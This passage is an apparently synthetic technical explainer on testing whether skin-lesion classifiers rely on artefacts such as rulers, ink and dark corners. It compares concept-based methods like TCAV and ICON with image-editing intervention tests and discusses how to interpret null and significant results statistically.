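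The researchers then trained the same design on a sample in which sex and drinking did not correlate. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so two-thirds of the advantage over chance disappeared. The original accuracy could also have come from sex alone. With groups of nearly equal size, a correlation of 0.23 means that guessing from sex would be right about 61 or 62% of the time, slightly more often than the original network.

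This is good evidence that the network relied on sex, but weaker evidence that ICON is better than a probe, because both methods had flagged sex. They disagreed about the other concepts, which the retraining did not test. The second network also did slightly better than guessing, so it may have learned a real sign of drinking that the first network did not need to learn, or another shortcut.

The researchers compared ICON and linear probes more directly on a network that estimated age from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the network's output to age and almost none to the other concepts, leaving 22% unexplained. Linear probes also ranked age first, followed by employment status, sex and reaction time. The researchers then took the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and checked them in two ways.

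They first assembled groups of people in which a concept, such as sex, no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error on these groups with its error on groups of the same ages where the correlation remained. A network that used sex to estimate age should make larger errors when the correlation is removed. The average change in error was no more than 0.07 years for any of the six concepts they could test, and none of the changes was significant.

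The other check is a conditional independence test of whether the output contains information about a concept beyond what age and the remaining concepts provide. It involves predicting both the output and the concept from those other variables, then looking for a correlation between the two sets of prediction errors. The date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, which were ICON's top three concepts after age, all passed. Employment status, which the probes ranked first after age, did not pass, though the researchers could not run the first check on it because the youngest group included no retired people.

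The agreement supports ICON, but both ICON and the second check test for associations that remain after accounting for other labelled variables. An unlabelled variable could cause the same error in both.

### When the stronger variable takes the credit

ICON avoids false alarms partly by assigning the variance that labels share to the label with the larger weight. This rule understates the influence of the label with the smaller weight when a network really does use it. In the third invented network, the score was 0.6 times the diagnosis plus 0.3 times the ruler, plus random variation. The ruler's effect was half as large as that of the diagnosis, but its share was only 7%. If the ruler had entered the regression first, its share would have been 36%. Rane and colleagues call the rule a convention, because the data do not determine which label should get the shared variance.

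The loss grows with the correlation. When a ruler enters second, its share is b²(1 − ρ²), where b is its weight in the score and ρ is its correlation with the diagnosis. For b = 0.3, and with the total variance held constant, this gives:

| Correlation between ruler and diagnosis | Ruler share |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 8.8% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% |
| 0.94 | 1.0% |

At a correlation of 0.94, a network that made moderate use of rulers would get nearly the same result as one that ignored them. This weakens the most impressive result of the false-alarm test, that ICON gave the lens artefact less than 1% at correlations of up to 0.94. The test of whether ICON detects real reliance used only images with a correlation of 0.30. To show that ICON can both detect reliance and avoid false alarms at high correlations, the experimenters would also have had to use highly correlated images to test the networks that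 relied on the artefact.

The problem is probably smaller for natural artefacts. Bissoto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between rulers and melanoma in ISIC 2019, and at that level, entering the ruler second reduces its measured effect only slightly. Two artefacts that nearly always appear together would still be hard to separate.

### Encoding that a straight line misses

ICON, like TCAV, detects only linear encoding. Suppose a ruler raises an activation in images of pale skin and lowers it by the same amount in images of dark skin. If the two kinds of image are equally common, the average change is zero, and ICON attributes no variance to the ruler even if later layers use the information. It counts that variance as unexplained, so the ruler's effect cannot be distinguished from that of an unlabelled artefact.

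Medical networks can encode information nonlinearly. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed the directions for age and sex from the activations of networks trained on eye photographs and chest X-rays. Linear classifiers could no longer predict age from what remained, but a small neural network could.

*When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) studies networks that classify cervical cells and gain a little accuracy from traces of the larger picture from which each cell was cut. Removing 82% of the linearly readable information about the source picture left this gain at about 0.9 percentage points, averaged over twelve network designs. In a separate experiment, adjusting the colours of test cells to match a different picture reduced the gain from 1.72 to 0.46 points. The networks were apparently using colour information that the linear method did not remove.

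Pahde and colleagues mention a non-linear alternative, concept activation regions, which represent a concept as a region of any shape instead of a direction. Rane and colleagues suggest a non-linear version of partial least squares. More flexible methods can also find more accidental patterns, so they need more labelled images.

### Variables missing from the table

ICON is an observational method that analyses images without altering them. It can correct for a variable only if someone has labelled it. In dermoscopy, lesion size is likely to be unlabelled, and it could be correlated with the presence of rulers because doctors may be more inclined to measure large lesions.

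Suppose a network's score depends only on lesion size, which has a correlation of 0.4 with rulers and 0.3 with the diagnosis. If size isn't labelled, the ruler enters the analysis first and is credited with 16% of the variance, although the network doesn't use rulers. The unexplained 78% suggests that a variable is missing, but doesn't show that the ruler's 16% is due to the missing variable. If size were labelled, it would account for 100% of the variance. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend including every available label and confirming the results with a separate test.

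### Balancing the audit images instead

An analyst can also remove the correlation from the images before running any concept test. In the invented collection of 1,000 images from the first section, 60 of the 200 melanomas had a ruler. Keeping all the melanomas and 200 benign lesions, 60 of them with a ruler, leaves 400 images in which rulers and diagnosis do not correlate. A classifier can no longer find rulers just by recognising melanomas. Choosing different audit images does not change the finished network, so if it has learned to use rulers, it will still use them on these images.

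Balancing the test set this way discards 600 images. Glocker and colleagues allow repeats when they draw balanced test sets, which keeps the sets large, although the repeated images add no new information.

Balancing one variable can leave others uncorrected, as Sharma's experiments show. They were designed to find out why disease classifiers got worse when age and sex were removed from the activations. The classifiers might have been using age and sex as shortcuts, or ageing and disease might change the image in similar ways. To remove age as a shortcut, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age and retrained the classifier on these pairs. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, a small loss of performance remained in at least 18 of 20 random pairings, which looked like a real biological overlap. This loss disappeared when the pairs were also matched by sex.

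The same could happen with artefacts. Images balanced for rulers may still have more ink beside the melanomas, and a ruler vector that partly represents ink would then partly represent melanoma too. Balancing several artefacts at once quickly reduces the number of usable images, especially when the artefacts are rare. For instance, derm7pt has too few images with dark corners to balance them for anything else.

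## Adding artefacts to images and measuring the change in diagnosis

In an intervention test, the analyst adds a ruler to a picture of a lesion, or removes one, and runs the original and edited versions through the classifier. The patient, the lesion and the camera are the same in both, so any change in the diagnosis comes from the edit. This avoids a limitation of balancing the audit images, which cannot correct for a variable that nobody has labelled. The test uses only the classifier's output, so outsiders can run it on a commercial product.

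### Comparing each lesion with itself

For lesion i, let pᵢ be the malignancy score without the artefact and pᵢ′ the score with it. The change is

dᵢ = pᵢ′ − pᵢ.

The average of dᵢ shows how far the artefact moves the scores, and in which direction. The flip share is the proportion of lesions whose score crosses the threshold, changing the diagnosis. Analysts should count flips towards malignancy separately from those away from it, because the two can cancel out in the overall figures.

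Pairing removes differences between patients that would otherwise look like an effect of the artefact. In the invented collection from the first section, 33% of the lesions with a ruler were melanomas, compared with 17% of those without. Suppose a classifier ignores rulers and gives every melanoma a score of 0.8 and every benign lesion 0.2. The average score is then 0.40 for images with a ruler and 0.30 for images without one, which looks like reliance on rulers. If the analyst instead adds a ruler to each image that lacks one, every dᵢ is zero.

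Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose scores vary between lesions with a standard deviation of 0.30, and a ruler adds 0.05 on average. If the analyst compares 100 lesions with rulers to 100 different lesions without them, the difference has a standard error of 0.30 × √(2/100), or 0.042, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. If the analyst instead compares 100 images with and without an added ruler, and the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.005.

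### Dark corners and a fixed threshold

In 2021, researchers ran this test on Moleanalyzer-Pro, a skin-lesion classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder. They started with images without dark corners, showing 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions, and made three more versions of each by adding small, medium or large dark corners. A score above 0.5 counted as malignant.

On the unedited pictures, the classifier had a sensitivity of 90.0%, a specificity of 96.5% and an AUC of 0.961. Adding small or medium dark corners did not measurably worsen its performance. Large corners raised the malignancy scores and lowered specificity to 87.9%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 21. Sensitivity rose to 96.7%, which was not a significant change, and the AUC was 0.962.

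The AUC can stay the same while specificity falls because it depends only on the order of the scores. Here are five invented lesions, each of which gains 0.10 from large corners:

| Lesion | Score without corners | Score with large corners |
|---|---|---|
| Benign A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Benign B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Benign C | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Malignant D | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Malignant E | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In both columns, the two malignant lesions score higher than all the benign ones, so the AUC is 1 each time. But lesions C and D cross the 0.5 threshold, so specificity falls from 3/3 to 2/3 and sensitivity rises from 1/2 to 2/2.

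A stable AUC in this kind of test can be misleading because every edited image has the artefact, whereas only some images in a clinic do. If lesion C has large dark corners and lesion D does not, C scores 0.55 and D scores 0.48, so benign C ranks above malignant D and the AUC falls to 5/6. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because a threshold that suits images with corners would miss cancers in images without them.

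The size of dark corners also matters for concept tests. A probe set that counts any trace of shadow as a dark corner may consist mostly of small corners, which this classifier tolerated, and provide little evidence of how the classifier responds to large ones.

### Ink and scale bars

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) used real ink instead of digital edits. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without marks from a surgical pen, and also cropped the marks out of the pictures. They tested a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe.

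| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58 out of 107. The researchers suggest that markings were more common beside melanomas in the training images, but the experiment did not test this. The cropped images gave better results than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have removed other distractions or made the lesion larger in the frame. Comparing marked images with cropped ones therefore overstates the ink's effect, which is more fairly measured by comparing marked images with unmarked ones.

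Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), an overlapping team, tested rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas, and ran the pictures through Moleanalyzer-Pro. Without a bar, the classifier had a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars reduced specificity significantly, to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst bar, the classifier called every mole a melanoma and still missed at least one real melanoma (sensitivity never rose above 95.7% with any bar).

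Only two of the bars significantly reduced the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. At least two others therefore lowered specificity without detectably changing how the classifier ranked the images, as large dark corners did. However, a test with 23 melanomas could miss a moderate change. Giving all the bars the single label "ruler", and fitting a concept vector to that label, can also hide large differences between their effects.

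These are results for older convolutional networks. The ink experiment took place in 2018, and later versions of the same products may respond differently.

### How much scores change without an artefact

A classifier can also change its diagnosis when someone photographs the lesion again. For *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions, varying the zoom and rotation slightly, and ran them through Moleanalyzer-Pro. The score changed by 0.102 on average between pictures of the same lesion, and the diagnosis changed in 7.5% of cases.

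That is close to the net effect of large dark corners, which changed the diagnosis of 19 of 233 lesions (8.2%) from benign to malignant. But ordinary variation should raise scores about as often as it lowers them, while the corners mostly raised them. An average of |dᵢ|, or a flip share that ignores direction, would hide this difference.

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, found less stable predictions in networks they had trained. In one set of clinical photographs, 24 of the 79 lesions with several pictures (30%) received inconsistent diagnoses. Rotating or flipping a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, altered the diagnosis for 16 of 101 lesions in the same set. They counted a lesion if any of its versions received a different diagnosis, so these shares grow with the number of versions and are not directly comparable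 with the 7.5%.

Repeat photography matters most for tests like the one with ink, where the two pictures in each pair were taken separately. In a digital test, both pictures come from the same file, and a trained network normally gives an unchanged file the same score every time. The useful control for digital tests is a sham edit, which changes a similar area of the picture without adding or removing the artefact.

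### Coloured patches, added and removed

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, included such controls in a test of a VGG-16 network. They trained it on images from the ISIC archive, where coloured patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They then removed patches from test images by inpainting, in which a second network fills a chosen area with plausible skin. They also cut patches out of benign test images and pasted them into malignant ones.

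The team also inpainted the patches in the training images and trained a second network on the edited images. The table compares the two networks, with 0.4 as the threshold for malignancy.

| Edit | Network | Average size of change in score | Diagnoses that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | Original | 0.268 | 21.1% |
| Patch removed from benign images | Retrained | 0.044 | 0.6% |
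| Patch added to malignant images | Original | 0.462 | 69.5% |
| Patch added to malignant images | Retrained | 0.206 | 33.5% |

Adding patches reduced the original network's sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191. Nauta and colleagues describe the 69.5% as a share of the malignant lesions that the network had first diagnosed correctly, but the fall in sensitivity implies that it is a share of all 361 images. Of the roughly 320 first diagnosed correctly, about 78% flipped. This percentage, rather than the 69.5%, is comparable to the spurious score used with planted artefacts, and it is close to the 74.9% in the more recent patch test of S²COPE.

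Removing patches had a smaller effect than adding them. One reason may be that the benign lesions photographed with patches were easy to recognise as benign even without them. The original network had a specificity of 0.788 on these images with the patches removed, but 0.537 on benign images that had never had a patch. Testing only the removal of patches would have made the network look much safer than it was.

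The retrained network had learned from images whose patches had been painted over, yet adding a patch still lowered its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, flipping about 39% of its correct malignant diagnoses. Filling the same areas with artificial skin caused no comparable drop in the scores, so the patches were not simply hiding important skin. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were unlike anything in the training images and therefore produced unreliable scores. If so, an insertion test can show that a diagnosis depends on an artefact even when the network never learned to associate the two. The patient is at risk either way, but removing a correlation from the training data would not fix a fault caused by unfamiliar patches.

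### Training on synthetic dark corners

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* gives another example of a network disrupted by an artefact it had not seen. The researchers trained three versions of the InceptionResNetV2 network. They trained one on images without dark corners. For the other two, they added synthetic dark corners to the training images of both classes, using hard edges for one version and more realistic blurred edges for the other. They tested all three on real images with dark corners, half of which showed melanomas.

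The table shows the results for the 846 images with large dark corners, before and after a program filled the corners with colours from the surrounding skin.

| Training images | Sensitivity, corners present | Specificity, corners present | Sensitivity, corners filled in | Specificity, corners filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | 99% | 1% | 81% | 43% |
| Hard-edged corners | 96% | 13% | 73% | 56% |
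| Realistic corners | 39% | 80% | 60% | 58% |

The network trained on images without dark corners labelled nearly every lesion a melanoma when corners were added. It cannot have learned this from a correlation between corners and diagnosis. The researchers point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so the network may have responded to the corners as it would to dark pigment.

Training on realistic corners raised specificity from 1% to 80% but lowered sensitivity from 99% to 39%. The AUC rose only from 0.58 to 0.63, so most of the change came from scores shifting across the threshold. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that the network learned to ignore dark corners. Filling in the corners also raised the share of lesions it labelled melanoma from about 30% to 51%, whereas a network that ignored corners would give similar diagnoses without them. The network may have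 come to treat large corners as a sign *against* melanoma. The filling itself could explain part of the rise, since a different filling program raised the share only to about 40%.

The results were better for medium corners, where realistic training raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.70 and specificity from 24% to 53%, but lowered sensitivity from 91% to 75%.

A more recent experiment on microscope images of tissue also found that the realism of the artefacts matters. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) adapted a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, to outline tumours. Pasting real artefacts into the training images made the model more robust to artefacts it had not seen, but erasing random areas of the same shape or replacing them with clean tissue did not. Because the model outlined tissue rather than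 diagnosing it, the result is stronger evidence for the method than for what would happen with skin lesions.

### Graded edits and generated images

When an artefact can vary in strength, testing it at several levels is more informative than only comparing images with and without it. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, added blur, colour shifts and brightness changes in several steps. As blur increased, the AUC of one melanoma classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.91, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.62. Changes in saturation had almost no effect. The researchers called a loss of performance unacceptable if it exceeded the difference between an expert and an average dermatologist.

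Blur destroys detail in the lesion, so a fall in AUC does not mean the network had learned to use blur as a cue. The design could also miss the kind of harm that large dark corners caused, because Petrie and colleagues calculated specificity at a fixed sensitivity. This amounts to choosing a new threshold for every level of the artefact, but a classifier in use keeps the same threshold.

*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests medical foundation models on images with simulated artefacts of graded strength, covering eight types of imaging. A program adjusts the strength of each edit until the image reaches a chosen similarity to the original. This makes different artefacts comparable in how much they alter the image, but not in how much they should affect the diagnosis. By the same measure of similarity, adding a patch in the coloured-patch experiment altered the images slightly less than removing one,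 but it flipped more than three times as many diagnoses.

Intervention tests can also check whether a repair has worked. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) added plasters, reddened skin and rulers to clean images and compared an original skin-lesion network with two repaired versions, one pruned and one retrained. Pruning, which deletes selected parts of a network, left much of the response to the artefacts. Only retraining strongly reduced the response to all three. Deleting the parts of a network that seem to represent rulers therefore does not guarantee that its diagnoses will stop depending on them.

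Generative models can make changes that are hard to paste in by hand. Rahman and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, to produce skin lesions with adjustable clinical signs. They wanted to change one sign at a time, but changing one also changed others. Increasing irregular pigmentation raised a separate detector's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its reading for blue-whitish veil by 7.2.

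About 80% of the generated images also had an average colour outside the range of nearly all real ones before a correction reduced this to between 7% and 13%. Colour alone affected the diagnosis, with darker images receiving higher melanoma scores. If the program darkened the surrounding skin when it added a ruler, that darkening could also raise the score. The images were only 128 pixels wide, which would leave little room for a ruler's tick marks.

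In the same experiment, the researchers also ran their test on 18 networks trained with shuffled melanoma labels. A standard significance test still flagged 13% of the effects as positive, because it treated each set of generated images as a separate observation even though they all came from one network. With hundreds of edited pairs, even a trivial change in score can be statistically significant. Comparing the change with that in networks trained on shuffled labels gives a better idea of whether it is large.

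### What an edit can get wrong

An edit tests the artefact only if the network responds to the edited artefact as it would to a real one. The hard-edged corners were a poor substitute for real corners in training and could be equally poor in a test. Hair is even harder to simulate, and Petrie and colleagues left it out because they could not make it realistic. Copying real artefacts from other photographs avoids some of these difficulties. Wegley and colleagues published masks marking the exact areas of the dark corners, frames, rulers and ink they found in ISIC 2019. An analyst could use these masks to copy a real ruler into another image or to select what an inpainting program removes.

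Removing an artefact can leave traces in the image. If the mask misses the edge of a patch, the program may continue the patch's colour into the gap, so Nauta and colleagues enlarged their masks before filling them. Every inpainted image in their retraining data was benign, so the network could also have learned that inpainted skin means "benign". They saw little evidence of this, but their sham edits give some reason for concern. Inpainting random areas lowered the original network's sensitivity from 0.902 to 0.870, and lowered the retrained network's more than twice as much, from 0.868 to 0.793. Inpainting equal shares of the benign and malignant training images would remove the association.

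An added artefact may also cover part of the lesion, which is why Nauta and colleagues excluded 131 of 492 malignant images. A removal program that fills in a corner or a patch has to generate the tissue underneath. If the real lesion extended into that area, the edited image shows a smaller lesion with a false border, and the score may legitimately change because the lesion looks different.

The reverse experiment erases the lesion and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so the tester does not have to choose an artefact. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) applies this test to models that answer questions about an image. If a model gives the same answer after the lesion is erased, that answer must depend on something else, though the test does not identify what.

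Some artefacts may act only in combination. Suppose a network has learned from a clinic that both measures and marks its suspicious lesions, and gives one benign mole these scores:

| | No ink | Ink |
|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ruler | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Adding only a ruler or only ink to the clean picture leaves the network's output at 0.30, but adding both raises it to 0.60. The interaction effect is therefore 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.30. An analyst who tested each artefact separately on clean images would conclude that the network relied on neither. The seven usual dermoscopy artefacts form 21 pairs and 128 combinations. Testing every pair is practical, but the computation needed to test every combination grows quickly.

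A network may respond to an artefact only in combination with another feature that people may not notice. For example, it could respond to rulers only in pictures with the colour cast of one hospital's camera, so pasting a ruler into another hospital's pictures would have no effect. Testers have a better chance of finding this kind of reliance if they add rulers to images from each source separately and remove rulers where they occur naturally.

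## What an inconclusive result does and does not establish

It is a mistake to read inconclusive concept scores, such as those of Nicolson and colleagues for rulers and dark corners, as a sign that the network is safe. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers make a similar mistake by presenting a non-significant result as showing no effect.

### Four kinds of inconclusive result

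An inconclusive TCAV result can take four forms. The scores in this table are invented, and the null score is always 0.50.

| Outcome | Example | Explanations if the network does not rely on the artefact | Explanations if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant in any layer | 0.52, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.51 at four layers | There is no effect to find | Poor vectors, non-linear encoding, effects that cancel across images, too few examples |
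| Significant with opposite signs | 0.68 at one layer, 0.34 at another | False alarms, or vectors that pick up other concepts | A poor vector in at least one layer, non-linear encoding that each vector captures differently, effects that nearly cancel, too few examples |
| Too variable to read | Average of 0.62, single vectors from 0.05 to 0.98 | Slopes near zero that change sign by chance | A poor vector almost at right angles to the gradient, non-linear encoding, effects that nearly cancel, too few examples |
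| Significant but small | 0.55, p = 0.001 | Slight entanglement that becomes detectable with many vectors | Weak reliance, strong reliance in a few images, effects that partly cancel, a vector that captures only part of the artefact, too few examples |

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists three possible explanations for a non-significant result: there is no effect, the study lacked the power to detect a real effect, or the effect is ambiguous. In a concept test, another possible explanation is that the concept vector does not represent the artefact.

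An analyst can check directly whether a vector is poor. Pahde and colleagues found the image regions that most strongly drove the activations with the largest weights in a vector. For a timestamp added to skin images, the main activations in the pattern-based vector responded to the timestamp, while those in the classifier's vector responded to other features. The same check would work for a ruler vector, even if the analyst doesn't know whether the network relies on rulers.

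Non-linear encoding is harder to spot. Suppose a quarter of the images have white rulers, which raise an activation, and another quarter have black rulers, which lower it by the same amount. A linear classifier could still label 75% of the images correctly by recognising only one kind of ruler, and that accuracy might look respectable. If a small neural network fitted to the same activations does much better than the linear classifier, non-linear encoding is a likely explanation.

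Effects can cancel because a TCAV score pools all the images of a class. If dark corners raise the melanoma output for small lesions and lower it for large ones, the score can be 0.50 even though dark corners affect the output for every image. Separate scores for small and large lesions would reveal this, but only if the analyst thinks to split the images by size. The choice of images can also hide an effect. The usual melanoma score covers only images of melanomas, so it can miss a ruler's effect on benign lesions, where raising the melanoma output causes false alarms. Pahde and colleagues instead count only images that contain the concept.

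Chance may explain significant scores with opposite signs. If the significance test were sound, an artefact with no effect would produce two or more significant scores in only about 0.3% of tests with eight independent layers and a threshold of 0.01. However, Pfau and colleagues found many more false alarms than the t-test's threshold implies. The layers also use the same example images, so one biased set can cause false alarms in several of them.

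If a score varies too much between runs to interpret, the next step is to add examples. If the scores then settle on one side of the null score, the output is probably sensitive to the vector. If the vectors become nearly identical but the score still varies widely between runs, many of the slopes are close to zero, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* explains. This suggests that the output is insensitive to this vector, but the network could still respond to rulers along a different direction.

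A small but significant score can hide a large effect in a minority of images. Suppose rulers strongly raise the output for 12% of melanomas, and the slopes for the rest are as likely to be negative as positive. The expected score is then 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56.

### How far a null result should lower the suspicion

How much a null (non-significant) result should reassure an analyst depends on the test's power, the probability of detecting reliance when the network does rely on the artefact. *Statistical significance and its critics* points out that a test may be unlikely to produce a significant result even if there is a meaningful effect.

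In a hypothetical set of 1,000 networks, 300 rely on rulers. The test wrongly flags 10% of the other 700, so it correctly clears 630. The last two columns give the chance that a network relies on rulers, given its test result.

| Power | Relying networks missed | Chance of reliance after a null result | Chance of reliance after a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 5% | 79% |
| 60% | 120 | 16% | 72% |
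| 20% | 240 | 28% | 46% |

With a power of 60%, 120 of the 750 null results (16%) come from networks that rely on rulers. With a power of 20%, 240 of the 870 null results (28%) do, which is barely below the 30% that the analyst started with.

The same calculation in terms of odds separates the starting belief from the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor here is the probability of a null result if the classifier does not rely on the artefact, divided by the probability of a null result if it does. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this is 0.9 / (1 − power), which is 2.25 at 60% power and 1.125 at 20% power. A value of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence either way. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, give 3 and 10 as the conventional levels for "substantial" and "strong" evidence. At this false-alarm rate, a null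 result reaches 3 only if the power is at least 70%, and 10 only if it is at least 91%.

Null results at several layers add less evidence than one might expect. If the tests at four layers were independent and each had 20% power, four null results would lower the probability of reliance from 30% to 21%. If all four vectors failed for the same reason, such as a biased set of ruler images, the probability would fall only to 28%, the same as after one null result.

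Nobody has measured TCAV's power to detect a melanoma classifier's reliance on rulers. An analyst can estimate it by training networks known to rely on rulers and running the same test on them. If the test detects 12 of 20 such networks, the estimated power is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. A null result on the real network would leave a 23% chance that it relies on rulers if the power were 36%, and an 8% chance if the power were 81%.

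The control networks should rely on the artefact about as much as would matter in practice. Adebayo and colleagues showed that TCAV can detect near-total reliance on a visible tag, but it could be far less likely to detect reliance in a network where rulers change one diagnosis in twenty.

### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

An ordinary significance test can provide evidence that an effect is not zero, but it cannot show that the effect is zero. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be negligible, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger effect in either direction.

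Halsey illustrates this with invented heart rates for red deer, where a difference of less than 10 beats per minute between walking and rutting (competing for mates) would not be meaningful. The method uses one test for a difference below 10 and another for a difference above −10. If both are significant, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.01 for example, the difference is too small to matter. In a second version, the p-values are 0.003 and 0.437, so a meaningful negative difference remains possible and the result is inconclusive. An ordinary test would have given a p-value of 0.245, which many researchers would have reported as "no difference". An equivalent method is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

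Requiring evidence of equivalence, rather than just a non-significant result, can change conclusions considerably. Researchers who repeated cancer experiments treated 15 effects as null results and counted a repetition as successful if both the original and the new result were non-significant. Eleven of the 15 met that criterion, but when Pawel and colleagues re-analysed the data with a generous equivalence margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only four showed equivalence in both studies.

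The same arithmetic works for TCAV scores. Suppose 30 ruler vectors average 0.52 and 30 random vectors average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in both groups. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.15, so with a margin of 0.10 the result is inconclusive. If the analyst trained 500 vectors in each group, the interval would shrink to between −0.01 and 0.05 and the scores would count as equivalent, but any bias in the ruler images would still go undetected.

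Choosing the margin is a more serious difficulty. Pawel and colleagues recommend that subject experts set it before the study. A dermatologist can say how many extra missed melanomas would be unacceptable, but has no basis for setting a margin on a TCAV score, which has no clinical unit. Schnoor and colleagues stress that the score ignores the size of the slopes. In an invented example, two networks both give 100 melanomas a melanoma score of 0.80 without a ruler, and label a lesion as melanoma when its score is above 0.5. In both networks, the vector represents rulers perfectly.

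| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a ruler on the logit | +2 for 50 melanomas, −2 for the other 50 | +0.01 for all 100 |
| TCAV score | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Melanoma score with a ruler | 0.97 or 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Melanomas missed because of the ruler | 50 | 0 |

An equivalence test on the TCAV score cannot establish a limit on the harm an artefact might do, whatever margin it uses. Network A would pass with any margin, yet a ruler makes it miss half the melanomas. Network B would fail with any useful margin, although rulers change none of its diagnoses.

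### What no changed diagnoses would show

An intervention test gives a clinically meaningful number, the share of diagnoses that change when the analyst adds the artefact. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if adding a ruler changes none of 300 diagnoses, the analyst can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. That limit rises to about 1.6% if one diagnosis changes and 2.1% if two do.

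This calculation is called the rule of three, and drug-safety researchers use it when a trial produces no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 images show melanomas, a ruler could still cause a false all-clear for up to 3/60, or 5%, of melanomas. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 melanoma images.

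The images must also be independent and representative. Five photographs of each of 60 lesions are not 300 independent tests, and if all five photographs of a lesion always give the same result, the limit is again 5%. A set that contains only obvious melanomas could miss changes in borderline lesions, whose scores lie closer to the threshold. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were, as well as how many patients took part. For edited images, a thorough method adds artefacts that look real and cover the varieties found in practice. Testing 300 images with one manufacturer's ruler gives no limit for another's, and Winkler and colleagues found very large differences between designs.

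### The dark-corner and ruler results

Nicolson and colleagues found weak and variable evidence of sensitivity to dark corners. This evidence justifies an intervention test with dark corners of several sizes, but it isn't enough to claim that dark corners change diagnoses or to predict whether they would cause false alarms or missed melanomas.

The contradictory ruler scores do not show whether the network uses rulers, so they should barely change any earlier suspicion that it does.

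Before they flipped the example images, the researchers described the often non-significant scores as "little evidence that the model is sensitive to the confounders". The phrase is accurate, but it would fit both a powerful test that found nothing and a weak test that could hardly have found anything, and nobody knows which kind this test was. In the same passage, they count the non-significant artefact scores, together with high scores for irregular clinical signs, as some evidence that the network works like a human expert. This treats a failure to detect sensitivity as a sign that there is none. They later judged that the clinical vectors could not produce meaningful scores, so the high clinical scores do not support that conclusion either.

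After the researchers flipped the example images, more layers gave significant scores, even though the network had not changed. Unless the new scores were false positives, some of the earlier null results came from poor vectors. The artefact vectors were also only 80 to 90% accurate, whereas in their work with computer-generated images the same researchers focused on vectors that were at least 90% accurate.

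### When the score is significant

A significant score is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the test has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a power of 60%, a significant score raises the probability of reliance from 30% to 72%. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, the probability would rise only to 34%. The actual false-alarm rate for TCAV on melanoma classifiers is unknown, but Pfau and colleagues' results suggest it could be high.

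*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found areas of its brain that appeared to predict the people's emotions. The finding was a false positive, produced by running thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones, which removed everything it had learned. A simple classifier fitted to the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell positive from negative sentences better than chance.

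The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks and comparing the results. For a melanoma classifier, this would show whether a high ruler score depends on training. Even if the randomised networks also score high, the score may be correct, because a random network still computes its output from the whole picture and a ruler may change that output.

The same paper describes a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, for example when researchers assume that a network uses information because a layer encodes it. Treating a significant TCAV score as proof of reliance is a similar mistake.

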